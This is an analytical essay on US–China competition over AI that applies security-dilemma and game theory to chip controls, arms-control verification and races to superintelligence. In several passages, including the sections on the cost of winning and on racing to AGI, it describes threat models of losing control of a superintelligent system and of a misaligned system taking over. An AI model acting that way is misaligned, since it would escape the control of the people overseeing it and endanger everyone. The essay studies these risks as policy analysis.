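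China has been building its own coalition. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) describes reports that emerged in August that Washington planned to warn its partners against joining initiatives with requirements incompatible with its own. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it opposed "creating bloc confrontation on AI". Each government could now point to the other's coalition as a reason for its own. The order of events doesn't prove that one coalition caused the other, and both governments may have wanted partners anyway.

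The phrase "hostile actors" has the same weakness as Acheson's argument in 1949. American officials can say that only hostile actors have anything to fear from the Declaration. But Chinese officials know that the Americans have China in mind, and would know it even if China had no hostile plans. If Chinese officials protest, American officials may see the protest as a sign of hostility.

Chip controls, though, are a harder case than a navy or an alliance. Britain's fleet protected British shipping whether or not it frightened Germany. Chip controls protect the United States only by leaving China with less computing power, so Beijing is right about their effect and could be mistaken only about the motive. American officials may want to slow China down because they fear what it would do with advanced AI, or because they want the United States to dominate. Helberg gave both reasons in the same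 remarks, warning about the leash and promising to win the AI race through "comprehensive victory". If Washington wants dominance for its own sake, Tang's condition fails and this is ordinary rivalry. If it wants dominance only to be safe, the case comes closer to a security dilemma, though a nasty one, since China can't be equally safe by the same means.

### Fear or ambition

A government's behaviour is better evidence of its motives than its statements, because an ambitious government would also claim to be defending itself. A frightened government should relax when it becomes safer, and if two precautions work equally well, it should prefer the one that harms its rival less. An ambitious government has no reason to do either. If China gave the United States good evidence that certain chips would serve only civilian purposes, and the United States still refused to sell them, that would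 suggest American ambition. Continuing to use rare earths to extract unrelated concessions after gaining secure access to chips would suggest ambition on China's part. Neither government has run these tests, and doing so would be risky because each would have to give something up before learning the other's motives.

Outsiders disagree about what the record shows. Van Jackson, in the APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, doubts that either country's intentions are defensive, although he takes feedback loops seriously as a possible cause of war. On the American side, Lin and Ralston (2026) describe analysts who see China's overseas port-building as a way to support military missions and gather intelligence, but their own results only weakly support the idea of a consensus about the Chinese threat.

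The United States claims to be afraid while it is ahead, and *The Damocles Delusion* gives a reason to think the fear could be real. In an American experiment, rising power made people perceive more threat than declining power did, and in Cold War documents a sense of American strength went with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this is right, a larger lead might not make Washington feel any safer.

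Opinions about a rival's motives can also change. Jervis notes that by the mid-1970s, 36% of American military officers thought the Soviet Union was mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether it wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

### What people in both countries think

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested for failures of empathy directly in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using a matched survey experiment on the American and Chinese publics. They found that people in both countries failed to see how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side, which is consistent with the theory. The pattern was especially strong among the Chinese.

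As a remedy, many scholars have recommended asking people to see things from the other side. Kertzer and his co-authors found that doing so changed which policies people preferred, but often made them want to escalate. This makes sense if the effect depends on what people already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened may want to calm it, while someone who sees it as an enemy may conclude that it is about to strike.

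Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies in parallel experiments in the United States and China, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that theorists expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts eased people's sense of threat much. The result on economic ties suggests that mutual dependence in the chip supply chain may not calm the two countries by itself.

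The findings don't all agree. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reports that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, but that changes in how people perceived the security dilemma explained little of the reduction. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently.

Officials, rather than ordinary citizens, decide on export controls, but these findings probably apply to them to some extent. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments on political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Having a committee decide may not help either. In three large experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published the same year, groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, such as assuming that the other side intended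 the harm it caused.

### Whether a state can prove that it means no harm

If a hostile state can just as easily claim to be peaceful, a harmless one can try to prove itself by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would be unwilling to make. Theorists call this a costly signal. Glaser and others suggest cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, or buying weapons that are mainly useful for defence, which works best when outsiders can tell them from offensive ones. A state that wants to conquer its neighbours loses more by taking these steps than one that wants only to be safe.

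The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when such a signal can succeed, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents his model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only it defects, 0 if both defect, and −1 if only its partner defects. A hostile state prefers to defect against a cooperative partner, so it gets 2 if only it defects and 1 if both cooperate. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. The first meeting is a trial at lower stakes, with its payoffs multiplied by a fraction, α.

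Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is benign. In a single meeting at full stakes, a benign state would defect, because cooperating would be worth (0.2 × 2) − (0.8 × 1) = −0.4 and defecting would be worth 0.2. Now suppose the states first hold a trial at half stakes, after which benign states trust only a partner who cooperated. A benign state would cooperate in the trial, because cooperating is worth 0.2 × (1 + 2) − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A hostile state would defect in the trial, because defecting at once is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and pretending to be benign in order to defect later is worth 0.2 × (0.5 + 2) − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.1. Each state can therefore tell from the trial whether the other is benign.

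The trial must be large enough that a hostile state won't cooperate just to lull its partner, but small enough that a benign state will take the risk. With these payoffs, and with trust t below one half, the trial works when α, its stakes as a share of the later ones, lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). At 20% trust, that range is 40% to 67%. Kydd shows that some workable range exists however little the two sides trust each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At 10% trust it is only 20% to 25%, and real governments can't measure trust or stakes that finely.

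Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, deny that such signals work in practice. They describe a "Goldilocks problem" in which a gesture nearly always carries either so little risk that a hostile state would make it too or so much that a benign state wouldn't. They add that intentions can't be known for certain and may change with the next leader. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers are always in a security dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

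Kydd's model is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty alone forces rational states to assume the worst, but it is a weaker guide to what people do. When Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play the game in a laboratory, benign players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated much less often than the model implies. Even the most credible signals left players with considerable doubt, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Committees may be especially hard to reassure. In an experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) on how people judge an adversary's resolve, groups changed their minds less than individuals when given new information.

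Most of the gestures now available on AI carry little risk for the government making them. The emergency channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA, and even a working channel would be weak evidence of good intentions, because a government bent on dominance would also want to hear about accidents. Lifting all the chip controls would be a very convincing signal, but if China turned out to be hostile, the United States could not take back the chips or the models trained on them. A limited sale for a purpose that Washington could check would fall somewhere in between. Jervis recommends breaking large bargains into small ones so that each side risks little at each step and can stop if the other cheats. But that takes time, and a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead within months may not believe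 there will be a second round.

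## Whether AI favours attack, and whether its military use can be seen

Some weapons alarm a rival much more than others, so the severity of a security dilemma depends partly on technology. Jervis identified two properties that matter: the offence–defence balance and distinguishability. The offence–defence balance is whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. When defence is easier, new arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's, and both sides can be fairly safe at once. Distinguishability is whether outsiders can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. When they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, and an aggressor reveals itself by building offensive ones. Combining the two properties gives four possible worlds.

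| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell the weapons apart** | Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | States still frighten each other, but can be safe together. Most of history fits, since fortresses protected a country while its army could also invade. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can prove it, but an aggressor may still win. Jervis gives no historical case, only an imagined one in which missile submarines have become easy to hunt. | Nobody has a reason to buy offensive weapons except an aggressor. Europe before 1914 would have fitted if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

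Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders wrongly thought attack had a big advantage. They raced to mobilise, although France and Germany could both have made themselves secure with strong defences. A mistaken belief that AI favours attack could cause similar harm.

The Cold War may offer another example of the safest world. Missile submarines can retaliate after an attack but can't hunt the other side's submarines, so two countries that rely on them can both feel secure. Jervis added that this works only if neither side takes the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously.

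AI doesn't fit a single category, because a program that finds software flaws and a swarm of drones have little in common as weapons.

### Cyber operations

People often state an offence–defence balance as a ratio, such as an attacker having to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio may change as both sides spend more. The paper writes the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. To measure the balance, it chooses a level of success, finds the smallest A that achieves it against a given D, and divides D by that A. A higher result means an easier attack. Because the result can vary with D, the balance can shift even if both sides increase their investment in the same proportion.

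Their simplest example is a border wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so building the other half much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks suggest that extra investment mainly helps the attacker exploit gaps when investment is low, but favours defence once the defender can cover nearly all of them.

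A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender spend the same amount, each has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. The attacker succeeds 61% of the time if p is 10%, 94% if p is 50%, and 9% if p is 99%. AI that makes flaws cheaper to find would raise p for both sides, so software could become much less safe before it became safer.

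The defender's success depends on quick repairs. If p is 99% but the defender can fix only nine in ten of the flaws it finds before the attack begins, the attacker's chance rises to 68%. The example also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever runs it first. Anthropic was relying on this when it gave Mythos first to companies that maintain critical software.

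The best test results from 2026 cover only the attacker's side. In July, the strongest American models completed most of a simulated network attack set by UK AISI and CAISI, but nobody was watching for intruders or disconnecting infected machines, and nobody had used the same models beforehand to find and repair the weak points. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the test shows what a given investment in attack (A) can achieve when investment in defence (D) is very low. To measure the balance between attack and defence, testers would have to keep the attacking model the same, give the defenders the same model and a few weeks' head start, and see how much the success rate fell.

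The results are still bad news for poorly defended organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that such organisations could face far more attacks if AI replaces scarce human operators. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, warns that frontier AI may help attackers more than defenders, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. A high price per search would hurt defenders more, since they have to check everything they own.

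On the other side, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several lasting advantages for defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, for example, and attacks take time and risk escalation.

For now, cyber operations probably belong in the most dangerous box, because outsiders can't tell repair work from preparation for an attack, as with Mythos, and attackers have plenty of old, unpatched software to choose from. Large companies and governments that get new models early may move towards the box where defence has the advantage, but a small hospital could remain exposed for years.

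### Biology, drones, intelligence and AI research

Attack probably has the advantage in biology too, at least at first. One release of a contagious germ can start an epidemic, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested and given to millions. But a government can't easily keep an epidemic away from its own population, so this advantage is more useful to a terrorist group than to an army. How much AI changes the balance is uncertain, because better models could also speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection. AI also makes secret work harder to spot. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that someone could use a drug-discovery model to engineer pathogens without any outward change in the laboratory.

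It is harder to say whether drones favour attack or defence. According to Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, most scholars have assumed without testing that new technologies favour attack. *Swords and Shields* argues that the effect of autonomous weapons depends on which uses matter most. Some munitions exist mainly to destroy air-defence radars, and swarms of cheap drones may overwhelm air defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern they describe may apply to swarms, which would help attackers until defenders had enough interceptors to cover the gaps. They doubt that it applies to missile defence.

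Military drones appear to be getting harder to recognise. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours, because much of the change would be in software. They also imagine a self-steering cargo ship with hidden missile launchers. Without a crew, it would not need the living quarters that help identify a warship.

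Whether AI favours attack or defence in intelligence analysis depends on what the analyst is looking for. A model that sorts satellite images can help a government spot an army gathering on its border, which makes a surprise attack less likely to work. The same model can help an attacker find the missile launchers it wants to destroy first. Foreign governments can't see which of these tasks the model is used for, so even a purely defensive system may worry them.

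AI research may reward whoever moves first, even though research by itself doesn't attack or defend anything. Jervis treated the reward for striking first as part of the offence–defence balance. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for keeping it separate from the relative cost of attack and defence, and for AI research the reward for being first is the part that matters. If a small early lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, both sides would have the incentives of the most dangerous box in Jervis's table, even if attacking remained difficult. If progress slows, or rivals can easily copy the leader's work, being first is worth much less.

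### Dual use and the "dead zone"

An agreement depends less on whether outsiders can tell attack from defence than on whether they can tell military activity from civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean the latter. They judge it by what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When the two are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look more closely to detect cheating.

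The other variable is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Distinguishability determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration makes it more dangerous to show them, because the more uses a technology has, the more an inspector will learn about things the agreement doesn't cover, such as weaknesses in other weapons or the trade secrets of unrelated industries.

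| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with few or no inspections, as with warships in the 1920s |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where agreements nearly always fail, as with anti-satellite weapons |

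Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and most of the work is identical until the last stage. But nuclear technology has few uses, and governments tend to keep it in separate facilities, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can examine a country's reactors closely without learning much about its tanks or aircraft. During the negotiations on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets. It also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, since that gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

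In the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but had trouble devising a way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle was harmless. Closer inspection might have resolved this, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such inspection could expose too much about other American activities in space.

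Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone as well. Military and civilian systems can run on the same chips and use the same models, so inspectors can learn little about what a building full of computers is for by looking at it. To find out, they would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses the system. This access could help a rival defeat the country's weapons or copy its products, so governments would refuse. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They suggest that states limit what others do with AI rather than what they possess, or that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems recognisable.

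The study's historical evidence is broad but not conclusive. It covers 24 weapon technologies, some of them divided into periods, for a total of 29 cases. Only five fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. The study used a written codebook, but its graders knew how the negotiations had ended. Five cases are also too few to show that agreement is impossible.

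A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground, so the United States no longer needed inspections to tell them apart. Neither superpower had made these changes to help arms control. Governments might deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware.

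### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they use Vaynman and Volpe's criteria to argue that superintelligence is an exception. With current methods, they say, a project to build it would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips. Rivals could watch the construction from satellites, so an agreement would not have to reveal much that they didn't already know. An economy also can't depend on a system that nobody has built yet. Governments could protect most of their other secrets by not running military AI where they train new models.

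The leading AI companies already build enormous data centres for commercial reasons, and several openly aim for AGI. From a satellite, a site training next year's commercial model would look just like one training a superintelligence. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking only the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

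Katzke and Futerman could reply that an agreement could forbid every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose and whether a company or an army was behind it. Inspectors would then need to recognise only large runs, which is much easier than recognising military ones. This seems the best version of their argument, and it is compatible with Vaynman and Volpe being right about military AI in general.

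Whether a limit on the size of training runs works depends partly on how much the economy needs runs above the limit. If smaller models are good enough for nearly all products, the largest runs are a niche activity, like nuclear power, and states can open them to inspection without losing too much. If ordinary businesses come to rely on each new generation of the largest models, a limit would be expensive and inspectors would be examining work central to the economy.

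Control also depends on the size of a training run remaining a good sign of danger. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a run over many sites, or if better algorithms made much smaller runs sufficient. As a hypothetical example, if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in ten years, and a state could hide those in an ordinary office building.

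Developers may not need a new training run to give a model new abilities. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain them from extra computation while working on a problem, and the data centres that provide it could be the same ones that serve ordinary customers. He still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring for now, because they need many chips and a lot of power, and can give some warning before a model is finished. But he doesn't expect the amount of training computation to remain a reliable guide to what a system can do.

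## When restraint is rational: prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

Even if inspectors could see every large training run, an agreement to limit those runs would fail if each government preferred to break it. A government facing one rival has four outcomes to rank: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. People with different views on AI policy mostly agree that joint restraint is better than a two-sided race and that holding back alone is worst, but they disagree about whether racing alone is better than joint restraint.

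If each side prefers racing while the other holds back to joint restraint, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. If each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone, the game is a trust dilemma. Each side then wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. This game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

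An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt mutual cooperation is also one, as a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation explains.

### How much trust restraint requires

The table gives one state's payoffs in a trust dilemma. The rival faces the same payoffs.

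| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is greater than two-thirds.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every possible value of p. The state would race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint, so no level of trust would make restraint rational.

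Suppose racing alone still pays 3, but the state can catch cheating early enough to respond before it falls far behind. Holding back alone then pays 1 rather than 0, so the expected payoff of holding back is 1 + 3p, and the required trust falls to one half. Two governments that trust each other no more than before might now be able to keep an agreement.

In general, the trust threshold depends on two differences in payoffs. The loss from being cheated, L, is the payoff when both race minus the payoff for holding back alone. The gain from cooperating, G, is the payoff for joint restraint minus the payoff for racing alone. If G is positive, the threshold is L/(L + G). In the original table, L is 2 and G is 1, so the threshold is two-thirds.

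If a two-sided race were worse than letting the rival win, the game would be chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 and a two-sided race has a payoff of −1. Holding back is then better only if the rival is less than 50% likely to hold back. Trust makes things worse here, because a government that expects its rival to hold back has a reason to race. Each side may also try to be the first to commit to racing, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

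### What it would cost to win

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that usually motivate racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If both are true, a country that tried to win would face war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

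An AI system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would remove the rival's main protection, so the rival might start a war before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it could win the race, which requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Better security wouldn't remove the danger, since a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack.

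Loss of control is both more likely and more serious with an AI system powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage. Such a system would have to leap ahead of every other country's forces and AI systems, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. If control failed, the system could defeat its owner's army as well as any other.

Finally, the company, project leader or security officials who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the argument that the United States should race to protect liberal democracy.

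In the matrix, these dangers could reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's own example has a much larger gap between joint restraint, which pays 10, and racing alone, which pays 2. A two-sided race pays 1 and holding back alone pays 0. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, though their payoffs are illustrative rather than estimated.

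The argument about power at home is weaker than the other two, because a leader who expects to control the system may welcome more power. Fear can also still easily lead to a race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They therefore race, and would hold back only if they were at least 90% sure that China would too.

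Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attack the prisoner's dilemma from two sides. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and list five catastrophic risks:

- a misaligned system takes over
- people use an obedient system to dominate others
- a rival starts a preventive war
- a series of disruptions leads to social collapse
- people gradually hand over control to AI systems that individually do as they are told

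These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to address the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, for example, the chance of at least one happening would be 23%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, a country has less to gain from racing alone and less to fear from holding back alone, so restraint requires less trust. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. A government's own racing also makes its rival more likely to race.

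### When shared ruin does not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His model has two states that each decide whether to be first to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the first state wins a prize, V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

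- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 80%, I is 1 and D is 100. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25.

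Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about which outcomes are still available. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma also includes a shared danger that takes 2 points from each side whenever either one races.

| Outcome for one state | Without the danger | With the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −2 |

With the danger, the game is a trust dilemma in which restraint requires two-thirds trust that the rival will also hold back. If the danger subtracts 4 points instead, the required trust falls to 40%. But if a state is certain its rival will race, it can reach only the two bottom outcomes, and racing is better by 2 points with or without the danger, however large it is.

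Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent will keep accelerating. As he notes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation model the choice before a race begins, and find that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that governments should negotiate before each is convinced that the other can't stop.

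Tan also assumes that holding back does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, a state gains some safety by staying out, even if its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. In its model, racing makes a state more likely to win, but winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while winning despite pausing carries none.

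For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about who will win, the formulas give three ranges. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 0.76 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 0.76 and 2.16 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 2.16 times, each pauses even if the other doesn't. If ability decides the winner more reliably, the two limits rise to 1.59 and 8.86 because cutting corners then gives a bigger advantage. Letting the loser keep 30% of the prize brings the lower limit back down to 0.81.

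These figures probably make a moratorium look easier than it is. In the model, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence first, but with every precaution. A real moratorium would forbid both states from building it, so each would also have to give up its chance of winning safely.

### More information and more rivals

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

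Suppose a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the team that is behind has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero, and the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The lead averages one-third, so the average risk rises to 67%. With five teams, the risk is 80% when capabilities are unknown and 83% when they are public, because each team is less likely to win and so gives up less by taking risks.

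Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied how uncertainty about capabilities affects investment in safety in races between states. Roussel and colleagues cite both models to support the claims that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level and that a smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. The first claim is discouraging for the United States and China if the gap between their best models is only a few months.

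More rivals also make an agreement harder to trust. If ten states could build superintelligence and each was 95% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60%, which is below the two-thirds threshold in the first matrix.

Governments may still have good reason to let each other verify compliance with an agreement. The teams in the Armstrong model can't make agreements, so information only affects how much risk they take. Information may help when rivals can stop in response to each other, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that if each firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, improving monitoring can therefore delay restraint at first, and support it only once monitoring is fast enough.

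### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

A government may fear what its rival would do with a lead, or it may fear what advanced AI would do to everybody. These fears have opposite effects on the trust threshold. Fear of the rival makes holding back alone look worse, which increases L. If the payoff from holding back alone falls from 0 to −4 in the first matrix, the required trust rises from 67% to 86%. Fear of the technology makes racing alone look worse compared with joint restraint, which increases G and lowers the threshold.

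But fear of the technology leads to restraint only if both governments feel it and each knows that the other does. Suppose the United States sees a danger that takes 2 points off its payoff and China sees none. China is still playing a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If American officials realise this, they will race too, despite their fear.

Both governments can also end up racing when both take the danger seriously. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other doesn't, it can expect at most a 60% chance that the other will hold back. That is less than the two-thirds chance needed to make restraint rational, so both race, although they would have held back if they had known each other's views.

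*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly prefer mutual restraint. Each has a small chance of being a hostile type that will arm whatever the other does. Under some conditions, the distrust created by that small chance spreads and makes an arms race certain.

Even a small chance of hostility can lead every government to race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of being hostile and racing regardless, so its rival can be at most 90% confident that it will show restraint. Another 15% of possible governments need more than 90% confidence before they will hold back, so they race too. That lowers the maximum confidence to 75%, which is too low for a further 25% of possible governments. Once they race as well, confidence can be at most 50%. The remaining half need two-thirds confidence,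 so they also race.

Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the chance of a hostile type is small enough, talks beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely, even though the states can't enforce what they say. In the example, talks would help if the 40% of governments in the middle admitted that they were going to race. A government that heard a peaceful message would then know it faced either the hostile 10% or the calm 50%. It would be 83% sure of the other side's restraint, which is enough. Hostile governments can still lie, so talks fail if too many governments are hostile.

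In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Fear of the technology can turn into fear of the rival. Tan points out that if each state considers itself the more careful one, then the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason each has to deploy first. If D is 100, and a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first is worth 10 more points. In the earlier example, deploying subtracted only 1 point, so the state would rush to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Warnings about AI could therefore speed up a race between governments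 that each think the other is more careless.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of the technology is growing. They cite expert statements, the creation of government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe and controllable. But most of this evidence comes from Western experts, officials and publics, so it is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing is equally worried or whether Washington would believe that it is. The Chinese delegation that dismissed loss of control in 2024 gave American officials a reason to doubt Beijing's concern. Bessent's later suggestion that the two countries discuss uncontrollable agents is a better sign, though talking requires little commitment.

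### Two players, one move and known payoffs

The matrix treats each country as one person, but the people who decide on AI don't necessarily share their country's payoffs. Roussel and colleagues note that American politicians also compete in elections every four years, so a policy good for the country may be bad for the party in power. A president might fear the immediate cost of slowing an industry more than a catastrophe that might come after he leaves office. Companies also have their own interests. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. Their answers fit a trust dilemma, but a chief executive who only wanted rivals to slow down might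 say the same.

Governments can also hold back for a while, watch each other and start racing later, so the threat of a future race may support restraint now. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

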